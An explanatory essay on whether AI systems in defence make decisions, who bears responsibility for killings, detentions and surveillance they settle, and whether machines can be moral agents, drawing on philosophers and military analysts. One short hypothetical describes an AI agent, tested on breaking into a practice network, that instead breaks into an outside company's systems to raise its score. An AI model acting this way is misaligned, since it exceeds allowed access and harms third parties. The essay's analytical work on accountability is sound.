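# When machines make defence decisions: the argument that tools become actors, and who is responsible

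## What is the argument that tools become actors?

Since the 1950s, writers on technology have argued that some software can stop being a tool and become an actor, because its output determines whom a state kills, detains or watches. Such software may search drone footage and propose targets, pick out people as suspects, or steer a weapon towards something that no person chose in advance. Most of the jobs that armed forces and security services use software for raise no deep moral question. A program that predicts when a fighter jet will need maintenance, an example from the political theorist Elke Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, determines little more than when the jet is serviced. The argument has no single author or fixed wording, and people who use it often mean different things by it.

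The argument has force because the rules of war assume that every act has a person who can answer for it. The tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, declared that "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Taddeo and Sutcliffe (2025), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an interview about Mariarosaria Taddeo's book of the same name, contrast that principle with how AI systems are developed and used. Many people build and use such a system, so investigators struggle to trace a bad outcome back through the chain of decisions. A system that learns can also behave in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended. Taddeo, professor of digital ethics and defence technologies at Oxford, holds that nobody can attribute moral responsibility without intention, which leaves what philosophers call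 a responsibility gap.

### The argument step by step

1. Some military and security systems produce an output that settles whom the state kills, detains or watches. Once the output exists, no person judges the matter afresh.
2. A decision of this kind calls for someone who can weigh the reasons for and against it, and who can answer for it afterwards.
3. A machine cannot answer for what its output settles.
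4. So when people let a machine's output settle such a matter, they have passed the decision to something that cannot meet the demand in premise 2.
5. People must therefore either keep such decisions for themselves or expressly assign to someone the responsibility for what the machine settles.

Premise 2 can be read in two ways, which lead to different conclusions. On the stricter reading, whoever makes the decision must also answer for it, so nobody may hand the decision to a machine, however good the machine is. The more permissive reading requires only that someone answer for it. A commander might then let a machine settle individual cases, provided that the commander has weighed the reasons for using it at all and has accepted responsibility for the results in advance. Taddeo leans towards the more permissive reading. She calls AI-driven defence unavoidable, thinks discarding the technology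 would be reckless, and asks for a new and fair way of attributing responsibility.

People who reject the argument altogether often reject premise 2. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports the view of Keith Dear, who runs a research centre at Fujitsu. Dear would test a machine on the laws of war as an army tests a soldier. He argues that once the machine outperforms people on those tests, it becomes unethical *not* to delegate authority to it. The deepest disagreement in the debate is probably about how much it matters who or what makes a decision to kill. Dear thinks it matters much less than whether the decision is right.

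### Why life, liberty and privacy

Premise 2 applies to decisions about killing, detention and surveillance, not to routine ones such as maintenance scheduling, which clearly don't require a conscience. When the state kills, detains or watches someone, it takes something that person has not agreed to give up, so it owes a reason to the person, their relatives or a court.

The losses differ in how far they can be repaired, and death cannot be repaired at all. A prison can release a man it held by mistake, but it cannot give him back the months. A woman an agency watches by mistake may lose less on any given day, but she often never learns of it, so she has no occasion to ask for the reason.

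Taddeo judges military uses of AI by just war theory, the ethics of when states may go to war and how they may fight. Among other things, the theory requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to use proportionate force. She does not apply it to a government that uses the same technology against protesters, migrants or minorities. Those uses fall outside her definition of defence, and she would judge them on other grounds, such as human rights. The boundary is harder to maintain in practice, because a government can later use a list of people to watch to decide whom to arrest or attack.

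### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "tools become actors" can express at least three claims, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The *functional claim* is that a system makes a decision when its output settles a matter that a person would otherwise have had to judge. The much stronger *moral-agency claim* is that such a system can itself have duties and deserve blame. The *allocation claim* is a practical one, that people must assign responsibility anew once a system makes the decisions.

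Suppose an intelligence service runs a program that scores every phone number in a region each night and starts tapping the hundred with the highest scores, without anyone reading the list first. A lawyer at the service could fairly say that the program decides whose phones the service taps, because nobody else does. She could also deny that the program wronged the people on the list, on the grounds that blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a lottery drum. She would then be accepting the functional claim and rejecting the moral-agency claim, without contradicting herself. If she also insisted that the head of the service sign for the list each morning, she would be making a version of the allocation claim.

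The argument depends on premise 1, which applies the functional claim to defence, and on premise 3, which in effect denies the moral-agency claim, at least for the machines in question. A *moral agent* is a being or body that can weigh reasons, act on them and be held to duties. If a targeting system were one, it could answer for its choices and premise 3 would be false. So the people who warn most loudly that machines are becoming "actors" usually have to assume that machines are not actors in the full moral sense. Both premises are open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about when an output really settles a matter and about what moral agency requires.

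### Weapons, recommendations and the loop

The military debate is mostly about two kinds of system. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A *decision-support system* is software that ranks, predicts or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person.

As an American example of decision support, Schwarz describes a test flight of a Reaper drone with an added computing pod. The pod let the drone find and track a target on its own, then propose that target to the operator. The US Department of Defense maintains that a person will always take the decision to kill, but Schwarz notes that the department also openly aims to have AI preselect possible targets at an accelerating pace. Nobody disputes that a person formally makes the final decision, but defenders of the functional claim question whether that person still judges the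 matter or only approves what the software has already settled.

Soldiers and engineers describe such arrangements by where the person stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it:

- With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens.
- With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
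- With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody is in a position to approve or stop the action.

Decision support normally keeps a person in the loop, while an autonomous weapon leaves a person on it or out of it. Actual weapons do not always fit this distinction. When Sutcliffe asked about autonomous weapons already in use, Taddeo named the KUB-BLA, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target), among those in the war in Ukraine, but added that for the moment a human operator is "still, somehow, in the loop". Her qualification is fair, because an operator in the loop may still lack the time or information to intervene. In a 1960 passage that Schwarz quotes, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete.

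For this reason many people ask for *meaningful human control*, which requires that people understand a system well enough, and keep enough influence over it, to answer for what it does. At the panel Computer Weekly covered, Schwarz said this demand conflicts with the purpose of the systems, which is to take the human further out of the loop. Taddeo is less concerned with who presses the button than with whether trained people can notice that a system is making a mistake and unplug it in time, which is a standard for someone *on* the loop. Dear called keeping someone in the loop as warfare speeds up "a choice to lose", and would place people before the loop, where they set the machine's task in advance.

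### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsible" needs as much care as "decide". Suppose a program marks a van as carrying fighters, an operator approves the strike, and the missile kills a family. The question "Who was responsible?" could then mean several different things.

*Causal responsibility* belongs to whatever made a difference to the outcome, including the program, the operator, the missile and the dust on the camera lens. Everyone in the debate agrees that machines can be causes. *Duty* concerns what someone was supposed to do beforehand. An intelligence officer, for example, may have had the job of checking the van against another source. *Blame* depends on whether someone did wrong, given what that person knew and could have done, so an operator who had ten seconds and a blurred picture may deserve very little blame.

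*Legal liability* is what a court can impose, and it does not always follow blame. A statute can make a state pay for an accident nobody could have foreseen. Under *command responsibility*, a commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. *Accountability* is the obligation to explain oneself to someone who is entitled to ask and can impose consequences based on the answer. A minister may have to account to parliament for a strike she heard about the next morning.

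When people say that a machine "cannot answer" for a killing, they mostly mean that it cannot be blamed or held accountable. In ordinary speech, this is easily confused with causal responsibility. *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility* (Lemmons, 1985), a January editorial in the computer magazine *Byte*, opens by remarking that computers have taken the blame for millions of human mistakes. Lemmons gives the example of a school system whose scheduling computer gave some pupils their lunch hour at 8:30 in the morning. Although the computer produced the timetable, the mistake behind it was human.

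### Where the idea comes from

The German philosopher Günther Anders published an early version of the argument in a 1956 book. Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) announced the book's first English translation for December 2025. One of its essays, *Über prometheische Scham*, concerns "Promethean shame", Anders's name for the inferiority that people feel before their own products. In it he tells a story about General Douglas MacArthur, who early in the Korean War proposed measures that might have set off a third world war. According to Anders, the authorities took the decision away from MacArthur and gave it to an "Electric Brain" instead of to another person. They fed the machine economic data about the United States and its enemy. They entered only what they could quantify, so dead people and ruined countries counted purely as profit or loss,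 and nobody asked the machine whether the war would be just. The machine calculated that the war would lose money.

Anders thought this was the better answer, more humane than the general's own proposal. He still called the episode the most momentous defeat humanity had ever inflicted on itself, because people had put such a question to a thing and waited for its answer. Whoever transfers responsibility from a person to a device, he wrote, also transfers his own. His objection therefore applies even when machines make no mistakes, unlike that of critics who complain only that the software is unreliable.

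The story may not be accurate. Anders presents it as common knowledge. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* repeats it on his authority, so it is not independent evidence, and historians usually explain MacArthur's dismissal by his open quarrel with President Truman. The philosophical point holds even if the episode did not happen as Anders describes it. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that computers "assume responsibility while humans stand by", washing their hands (as translated in Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*). He meant this as a bitter description of people shedding a burden.

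In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum compared two sorts of program. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, was based on explicit theories, so a user who disputed its result was disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, unless the program contained an error. Many of the programs that governments and armies relied on, including target selection systems used in Vietnam, were patchworks of techniques that programmers had combined until the programs worked. Their users had no theory to dispute, and Weizenbaum concluded that no human was any longer responsible for their output.

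Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, contrasts calculation with judgement. Just Tech's article of the same name summarises deciding as a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum's "deciding" is thus narrower than the everyday word, and he could grant that computers decide. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (2024), he says that computers can make such decisions but that people ought not to give them the task. He wanted a moral limit, which better engineering would not remove.

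The most quoted version of the argument comes from a page of capital letters, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course: "a computer can never be held accountable", and therefore must never make a management decision. The evidence for its origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a February 2017 tweet, and the 1979 date rests on the word of the person who posted it. That person had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives and learned that an archivist had searched several times and found nothing. The page could still be genuine, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. A post on the forum Metabunk quotes a January 2025 article on IBM's website that credits the line to an "IBM Training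 Manual, 1979", but IBM may have copied the existing attribution.

The conclusion follows only if nobody may make a management decision unless they can be held accountable for it. The argument does not state this premise, which is premise 2 applied to the workplace instead of the battlefield. Another comment in the same Metabunk discussion rejects the inference on the ground that whoever delegated authority to the tool is certainly accountable. On that view, the computer may make the decision as long as the person who delegated it can be found and held accountable.

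## When does a system stop carrying out a decision and start making it?

Saying that someone has delegated a decision to a computer assumes that the computer now makes it. But an officer who sets a gun to fire at any missile that approaches her ship can say that she made the decision when she switched the gun on, and that the gun only carried it out. If she is right, the functional claim is false for her gun, so anyone who defends the claim needs a way to distinguish making a decision from carrying one out.

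Calling a system an "agent" does little to clarify whether it makes decisions or carries them out. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, describes a tension between how computing and philosophy use the word. AI researchers often call a system an agent without presupposing that it has an inner life or any serious moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean something more demanding. So an army that buys an "AI agent" learns very little from the name about who will decide what.

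### Whether the system learns

The best-known test comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They call a system an agent if it meets three conditions:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes, as a system does when it learns.

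Autonomy in this sense is much weaker than what soldiers mean by the word, since even a ticking clock has it. Far fewer systems are adaptable, but whether a system is adaptable depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to look at.

Whether a machine counts as an agent can depend on what an observer sees of it. Around 1960, Donald Michie built Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses, out of matchboxes. Each of its roughly 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. A person draws a bead at random from the right box and plays that move for the machine. After a loss, the person removes a bead for each move the machine made, and after a win adds more of the same colours, so the losing moves gradually disappear. The learning isn't visible in a single game, but someone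 who watches a hundred games sees the rules of play change, and for that observer Menace is an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes and reads the instructions finds one fixed procedure for moving beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

By the same reasoning, a targeting program could count as an agent to the operator who sees only its output, but not to the engineer who reads its code. That is tolerable in a theory of software but awkward in a theory of who decided to kill someone, because the answer would depend on how much of the code the supplier had shown the army.

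The test may also count too many things as agents. *From AI to Octopi and Back*, a forthcoming philosophy chapter, argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three conditions, even though we cannot attribute agency to a tentacle. An email filter that learns what its user considers junk also meets them, while a gun that fires by fixed rules does not. Floridi and Sanders wanted to show that something without a mind can still do good or evil, and their conditions may be adequate for that, but they are less useful for working out who made a particular decision.

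### What the system may weigh, and whether people can ignore it

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, start from the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese people. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot circling above the village, kept it from being worse by landing several times to help the villagers and confronting Calley face to face. Probasco and Jang imagine a future massacre with a drone overhead instead of Thompson, and they distinguish three roles the drone could have.

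A drone that only films the village or relays radio messages is a *tool*, because people have given it a narrow job with a well-specified goal. If it tells the lieutenant that the people in front of him are civilians and that he should stop firing, it becomes a *coach*, because it is weighing the operation's goal of destroying the enemy against its goal of protecting civilians. If it threatens to shoot soldiers who carry on, it is an *enforcer*. A coach has more discretion over goals than a tool does. An alarm clock that rings at six is a tool even though it interferes with its owner's wish to sleep, but one that recommended finding a job with later hours would be a coach. An enforcer differs from a coach in that people can't disregard it, though Probasco and Jang treat this as a matter of degree. A drone that reports the lieutenant's refusal to headquarters leaves him less freedom than one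 that only advises him.

The scheme captures something that Floridi and Sanders's conditions miss, since a system that ranks an army's goals does some of a commander's work. But it has two dimensions and only three categories, so a machine can fit more than one. A landmine is a tool because it has no discretion over goals, but it also meets what is supposed to be the test for an enforcer, because nobody can persuade it not to explode. The scheme seems to fit machines that communicate with soldiers better than machines that act on their own.

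A landmine also shows that being able to stop a system is little guide to who made the decision. Nobody thinks a bullet makes decisions, even though it cannot be called back once fired. Losing the power to stop a system matters when the system also has something left to decide.

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that people can fully control an action and still not own the decision, if the reasoning behind it was not theirs. A system that controls the number and variety of options its users see can steer them towards something they would not have chosen independently, often without their noticing. On this view, an analyst who picks one of three targets from a machine's list has made only part of the decision, because the machine had already discarded other possible targets.

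### Whether anyone could have foreseen the choice

On another view, a system makes a decision when nobody could have foreseen its particular choice. If someone could have foreseen it, that person arguably made the decision by letting the system run.

Taken literally, this test has the odd result that a landmine picks its victim, since the soldier who buries it cannot foresee that it will kill a certain farmer on a certain morning two years later. But the soldier can foresee that enough weight on the plate will set off the charge. The test should therefore be whether an engineer who knew how the system works and every relevant fact about the situation could say what it will do without running it. An engineer with that knowledge could predict what a landmine will do.

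With this condition, the test picks out many systems that learn from data, and probably also the hand-written targeting programs that worried Weizenbaum. Foresight also comes in degrees. An engineer may know that a program mistakes about three buses in a hundred for missile launchers, without knowing which ones. She has then foreseen the errors as a group, which is often enough to give her a duty to do something about them.

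What people can foresee also changes with experience. Suppose a developer tests how well an AI agent can break into a practice network, and the agent breaks into an outside company's systems instead, because information stored there would raise its score. Nobody at the developer picked that target. But if the same thing happened in the next test, the developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

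### Five systems compared

The *Phalanx*, one of the five systems below, is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at objects whose speed and course fit fixed criteria. Another of the five, the *language-model agent*, is a program that uses the kind of model behind chatbots to carry out a series of steps towards a given goal. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* contrasts an ordinary chatbot, which might suggest when to visit Italy, with an agent, which would go on to book the flights and the hotel. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project aims to give military planners AI-assisted planning and automated workflows.

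Here are the results for a typical version of each system, as its operator sees it. Some of the entries are open to argument.

| System | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Discretion over goals? | Can people ignore or stop it? | Could an engineer foresee the particular choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | No, unless it has a timer | No | None | No | Yes |
| Phalanx gun | Yes | Yes | No | None | Yes, if they act within seconds | Mostly |
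| Loitering munition with trained target recognition | Yes | Yes | Usually not in flight | Little | Usually, until the final dive | Only as a probability |
| Target recommender | Yes | Yes, if it updates its list unprompted | Only if it learns from feedback | Some, if it ranks targets | Yes | Rarely |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a task | Wide | Only if someone is watching | Rarely |

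The tests give largely the same result for the landmine and the Phalanx, which carry out decisions, and for the language-model agent, which makes some. Their results differ for the loitering munition and the target recommender, both of which armies already use.

The first case is the loitering munition. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, says that people usually approve such weapons' attacks, but cites reports that Ukraine has used some that strike without approval in the last stage of flight. An officer might send one out with orders to attack tanks in a certain valley. The munition doesn't learn during the flight, so it fails the condition of adaptability. It has almost no discretion over goals, and Probasco and Jang list target recognition among their examples of tools. But nobody can say for certain whether it will mistake a particular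 tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank.

The foreseeability test seems to give the better answer here. A soldier with the same order would have had to look at the tractor and judge what it was, and the munition's output now settles that question. The officer still decided to attack tanks in the valley, so the munition made only one of the several decisions involved.

It probably helps to ask what the order left the system to decide. A landmine can carry out an order to kill whoever steps on a certain spot, because that order leaves it nothing to decide. The Phalanx's criteria for speed and course leave it very little. "Attack tanks" leaves a system to decide what counts as a tank in bad light. "Find the militants in this city" leaves it to decide almost everything that matters, including what a militant is, and a recommender that ranks the results has also started to weigh one target against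 another. A language-model agent that is given a goal and left to find the means has to make a series of choices that its user may never have thought of.

The target recommender is still hard to classify, because a person can reject its recommendations. Whether that person is still exercising judgement depends on how people treat a machine's advice, which we can't learn from a definition of "agent".

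Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes describing each system by a profile rather than looking for a single line. The profile has five dimensions: how far the system pursues goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it plans over long periods and whether it acts for reasons. The Phalanx affects the world very directly and plans hardly at all, while a language-model agent that drafts campaign plans has roughly the opposite profile. This explains why the tests disagree, since they measure different things. But a court or a commander eventually has to say whether a person made a particular decision, and cannot do so from a profile alone.

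### Robillard's objection

The philosopher Michael Robillard (2017) thinks the search rests on a confusion. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he calls it incoherent to think of a weapon as making genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. He is criticising an argument that Sparrow (2007) made famous in *Killer Robots* by asking whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity.

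Robillard argues that the weapon is either a genuine agent, able to guide itself by moral reasons, or something like a social institution in physical form. If it is an agent, it bears responsibility for what it does, but it also has rights or interests, and switching it off or making it fight for us could be a serious wrong. If it is not an agent, responsibility goes back to the people who wrote and used its decision procedures, according to what they knew or should have known. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), a blog post that draws on the article, he says it makes no moral difference whether collective decision procedures exist as software or as an office building full of workers. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other equipment malfunction.

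*What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), an article in the same journal, claims more directly that the weapon decides nothing. It describes such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers have made.

This description works for a program whose programmers wrote every rule, but much less well for one that learned its rules from data. To build a recogniser for military vehicles, engineers typically collect thousands of pictures, have people label them, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers until the program's answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for which shapes count as missile launchers. When the finished program marks a particular van as a target, its programmers have chosen neither the van nor the rule that picked it out. A reader who commented under Robillard's post similarly argued that people first program the weapon to learn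 and then program it to fire according to what it has learned, which makes the connection between anyone's act and the outcome very weak.

The argument from learning therefore succeeds against the claim that the programmers had already made every targeting decision, but it is less effective against Robillard's own position. He admits that what the weapon does may not match the intentions of any individual who contributed to it, but replies that this happens in every large organisation. A ministry, for example, can adopt a policy that none of its officials wanted. He also concedes that something about learning algorithms could make a machine's decisions its own, but insists that the machine would then be a genuine agent, with all that agency implies.

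The weak point is probably the choice itself. We ordinarily say that a ministry decided something even when no single official did. If a weapon resembles a ministry, it too can settle a question that no individual settled, which is all the functional claim requires. Floridi similarly holds, in a lecture announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, that AI systems act effectively and with serious consequences but without any understanding or intention. Robillard would call this a "weird moral chimera". His argument counts against anyone who wants the machine to be a full moral agent when it decides and a mere object when blame is assigned, but not against someone who never claimed that it was a moral agent.

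His comparison with an office building also leaves out that an institution made of people contains someone who might refuse. At My Lai the chain of command produced a massacre, and a pilot from the same army landed his helicopter and objected. Software contains no such person unless its makers build in some substitute, which is why Probasco and Jang's drone is an interesting idea. This seems to be a moral difference between the institution and the software, even if it doesn't make the software an agent.

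On responsibility, though, Robillard has support from computer scientists. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, model an artificial agent as a program controlled by a table, and compare the user's view of it with the designer's. They hold that a program that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Many recognisers that learn only before their release seem to fit this case, because their numbers stay fixed once an army is using them. They argue that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even when a program can rewrite its whole table. People chose the training data and decided that the program was ready, so they can remain responsible for a decision even when learning has moved it to the machine.

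### Agency shared between people and machines

Both Robillard and his opponents assume that a decision belongs either to people or to a machine. Bode, a professor of international relations, disagrees. She argues that agency, which she understands as the capacity to decide and act, is *distributed*, meaning that it arises from the interaction between people and machines, and we cannot understand it by studying them separately.

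She argues against a view she finds in American and British military documents, in which people are in charge and give machines the jobs that machines do best. Engineers have used lists of what people and machines each do well since at least the 1970s. Critics replied that replacing a person with a machine creates new weaknesses, because people are bad at staying alert when they monitor an automated system. Software that searches surveillance data lets analysts find patterns in far more material than they could read, but it strips out much of the context they would need to understand what the people in the data were doing. This changes the analysts' choices even if the software never overrules anyone.

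People also shape the machine's side of the interaction. Programmers chose the design and workers labelled the data, so Bode doesn't think that purely "machine" agency exists apart from human choices. She places each practice on a spectrum according to how much room it leaves for human judgement. Air defence crews who have a few seconds to authorise a shot are well towards the machine's end. *Who acts?* (2026), a conference paper, similarly argues that people and AI systems jointly constitute agency in military AI.

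This description is hard to fault, and it fits the loitering munition better than any of the tests in the table. It is less clear whether it helps to assign responsibility. Bode borrows from a school of sociology the idea of an "actant", which is "whoever or whatever takes part in the process", a definition broad enough to include dust on the camera lens. Taking part in this sense is a causal contribution, which nobody can convert directly into a share of blame. If investigators concluded that the machine had contributed 40 per cent of the agency behind a strike, they could not punish it for 40 per cent of the deaths, and the people involved would have an excuse for that part.

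Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, see this danger even though they share much of Bode's starting point. They too think agency emerges from social interactions and varies with the observer. They point out that, for this reason, companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then pass from the company to an opaque neural network.

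Bode does not want to excuse anyone from responsibility. She warns of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which a person with little real influence over an automated process takes the blame when it fails. She advises armed forces to map their interactions with machines and identify where people are exercising less judgement. They might accept that in data processing but not in nominating targets.

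Such a map could help an investigator. Suppose the operator who approved the strike on the van had ten seconds to look at it, a contractor had labelled the training pictures carelessly, and a general had demanded so many strikes a day that ten seconds was all anyone got. An inquiry that looked only for the person who pressed the button would stop at the operator. The map would also point to the contractor and the general. To judge between them, the investigator would still need to know what each had a duty to do and could have known at the time.

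## Can a machine be a moral agent?

An investigator may ask what duty the operator, the contractor and the general had, but will not normally ask what duty the program had. Nicholas Carroll (2026) gives the usual reason in *Moral Machines on the Battlefield*, an article for The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence. He writes that machines can assist with decisions, but that bearing responsibility is "a uniquely human burden".

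The view that only human beings can be moral agents is too narrow if taken literally. Courts hold companies liable, and governments condemn other states for starting wars, though neither a company nor a state is a human being. So anyone who denies that a machine can be a moral agent needs to explain what an institution such as a ministry has that a targeting program lacks.

### What states and companies can do

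Toni Erskine, who studies international politics at the Australian National University, based an account of machine agency on this comparison in 2024. She distinguishes *flesh-and-blood* moral agents, who are people, from *institutional* ones, such as states, and *synthetic* ones, which would be machines and do not yet exist. She was still presenting this account in July 2025, at a University of Oxford workshop. The workshop's programme, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), also lists a talk on whether a mixed group of people and AI systems can deserve blame.

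All three would need the same capacities. A moral agent can deliberate about what to do, understand its actions and their likely results, reflect on its reasons for them, and act on that thinking. A war criminal has these capacities too, which is why we can blame him, so "moral" here does not mean good. Small children are human but don't yet qualify. Erskine also points out, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that most adults qualify despite limited knowledge, patchy rationality and considerable dependence on others, so the threshold cannot be very high.

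An organisation reaches it, on Erskine's account, if it has:

- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities
- a way of making decisions that can commit it to a policy some or all of its members did not favour, and that lets it evaluate its reasons
- the means to turn its decisions into action
- an identity that lasts over time
- a conception of itself as a unit.

Most states have all of these. A cabinet collects intelligence and argues over it, which is deliberation. After a disastrous campaign, the state may hold an inquiry and rewrite its rules, which is a kind of reflection. The G7 fails the test because it cannot decide and act as one body, so its member states must take the blame for what it does. The list does not include consciousness. Erskine thinks theorists have been wrong to try to show that states resemble individual people in every respect, when they need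 only show that states can do what duties require.

This also explains why blaming individuals is sometimes not enough. No single person can wage a war of aggression. Ministers and soldiers are responsible for their own parts in it, but blaming only them leaves out the state that went to war.

### Reflexive autonomy

Many machines already gather information, select an option and carry it out. If consciousness isn't required for moral agency, their main hurdle, according to Erskine, is autonomy in a much stronger sense than the military one. The Phalanx gun can work by itself, but it only reacts. A synthetic moral agent would need *reflexive* autonomy, which is the ability to evaluate and revise the programming it was given and to act on reasons of its own. Until a machine can do that, its plans and preferences still belong to the people who built and operate it. Erskine holds that no existing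 machine has this capacity, and she leaves open whether one ever could.

The answer depends largely on what counts as revising. Menace, the matchbox machine, learns to win at noughts and crosses but does not evaluate whether winning is a worthwhile aim. Similarly, a program that rewrote its own code to hit more tanks would change its means but not its aim. A soldier, however, can ask whether they should hit the tanks at all, and a state can drop a policy or amend its constitution.

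Erskine's wording could also set too high a standard. People do not choose the upbringing that gave them their first values, and they cannot rewrite their own brains, but they can examine one aim in the light of others and sometimes give it up. If the human threshold is as modest as Erskine says, it seems fair to ask no more of a machine. On that reading, reflexive autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers could test for it. They would give a system an aim, show it a good reason against that aim, and see whether it abandoned the aim for that reason, though few armies would want to buy a weapon that could do this.

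### Good and evil without a mind

Floridi and Sanders require much less of a moral agent. They define agency without mentioning minds, and in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* they define moral agency by a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose an air force decides that no strike may put more than a certain number of civilians at risk. A targeting program that always stayed within the limit would be good, and one that exceeded it even once would be evil, whatever was going on inside it.

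In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders describe a traditional division between moral evil, such as torture, which people cause, and natural evil, such as earthquakes, which nobody causes. Harm from autonomous software fits neither description well, and they treat it as a hybrid.

But Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility. Their moral agents need not have free will or mental states, and need not be responsible for anything. Much of their disagreement with Erskine is therefore about what "moral agent" means. Their view is useful because it gives engineers a reason to condemn and withdraw a program without first finding a culprit. But it does not show that a machine can answer for a killing, so it does not undermine premise 3 of the main argument, that a machine cannot answer for what its output settles. The danger is that a minister who hears a program called a "moral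 agent" will assume that it can take the blame.

### Moral entities that are not moral agents

In *Computer systems*, Deborah Johnson (2006) thinks both sides of this debate have missed something. She starts from five conditions that philosophers commonly place on action: the agent has an internal state of the right kind, something happens outwardly, the internal state causes that outward event, the event has an effect on the world, and the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed. A computer that switches off a life-support machine meets the last four.

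Johnson thinks a machine fails the first condition, because the internal state must be mental and must include what she calls an *intending to act*. John and Jack may both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and have a gun to hand, yet only John shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to an intending that John formed freely.

Some of her opponents reply that neural networks are unpredictable, so they may be free too. She answers that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. That seems right, but it only gives us reason to doubt that computers are free, which is weaker than her conclusion that they "are not and can never be" independent moral agents.

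Johnson's positive view is more persuasive. She argues that when someone uses a computer system, the designer's intentions, the system's built-in readiness to behave in certain ways, and the user's intentions all contribute to what happens. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. Neither the designer nor the soldier who buried the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. A rock that falls on a child has no such history. Johnson therefore calls computer systems *moral entities*, meaning that their design makes a moral difference, but not moral agents. Brey (2014) similarly calls artefacts "moral factors", but allows that some future robots may resemble human moral agents in their capacity to deliberate.

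Johnson says that a program's ability to learn does not make it responsible for what it does. She imagines a program that searches for vulnerable computers, infects them, and gets better at it in ways its designer cannot follow. In her view, the designer and the user took a risk with consequences they could not foresee, and should have been more careful. This describes the recognition and recommendation systems that armies now use better than an account that blames the program.

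Johnson's argument is less convincing as a claim about every possible machine. Johnson relies heavily on the fact that people make computers, but people also make other people. Christian List, a philosopher who works on group decisions, points out that parents do a lot to shape their children, yet we don't normally hold them responsible for what the children do as adults. Johnson could reply that parents, unlike weapons designers, don't build a child for a purpose. Even so, whether a being is a moral agent surely depends on what it can do now, and its origins are at most evidence of that.

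### How far the comparison with companies goes

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the comparison further than Erskine does. He suggests that a company or a state is already an artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. Both kinds of system can form representations of the world, have goals, and act on both, which makes them agents. To be moral agents, fit for responsibility, they must also be able to judge their options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements. This requires the information to make the judgements and enough control to choose between the options.

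Some companies meet these conditions. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not hold anyone legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Theorists of group agency conclude that the company itself should have been held responsible. Companies have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge what they do and get a reasoned reply. List calls this being *conversable*, a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. List does not claim that any AI system was conversable when he wrote, but he sees no reason in principle why one could not be.

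List acknowledges that organisations differ from machines because they contain people. A ministry can respond to an argument about civilian deaths because some of the people in it understand the argument. He replies that it does not matter how an organisation responds to reasons, so long as it does. This works for ministries, but applying it to machines assumes that something could respond to moral reasons even if nothing in it understood them, which is the point in dispute. The comparison shows that a moral agent need not have a single mind of its own, but it does not show that a moral agent could contain no minds at all.

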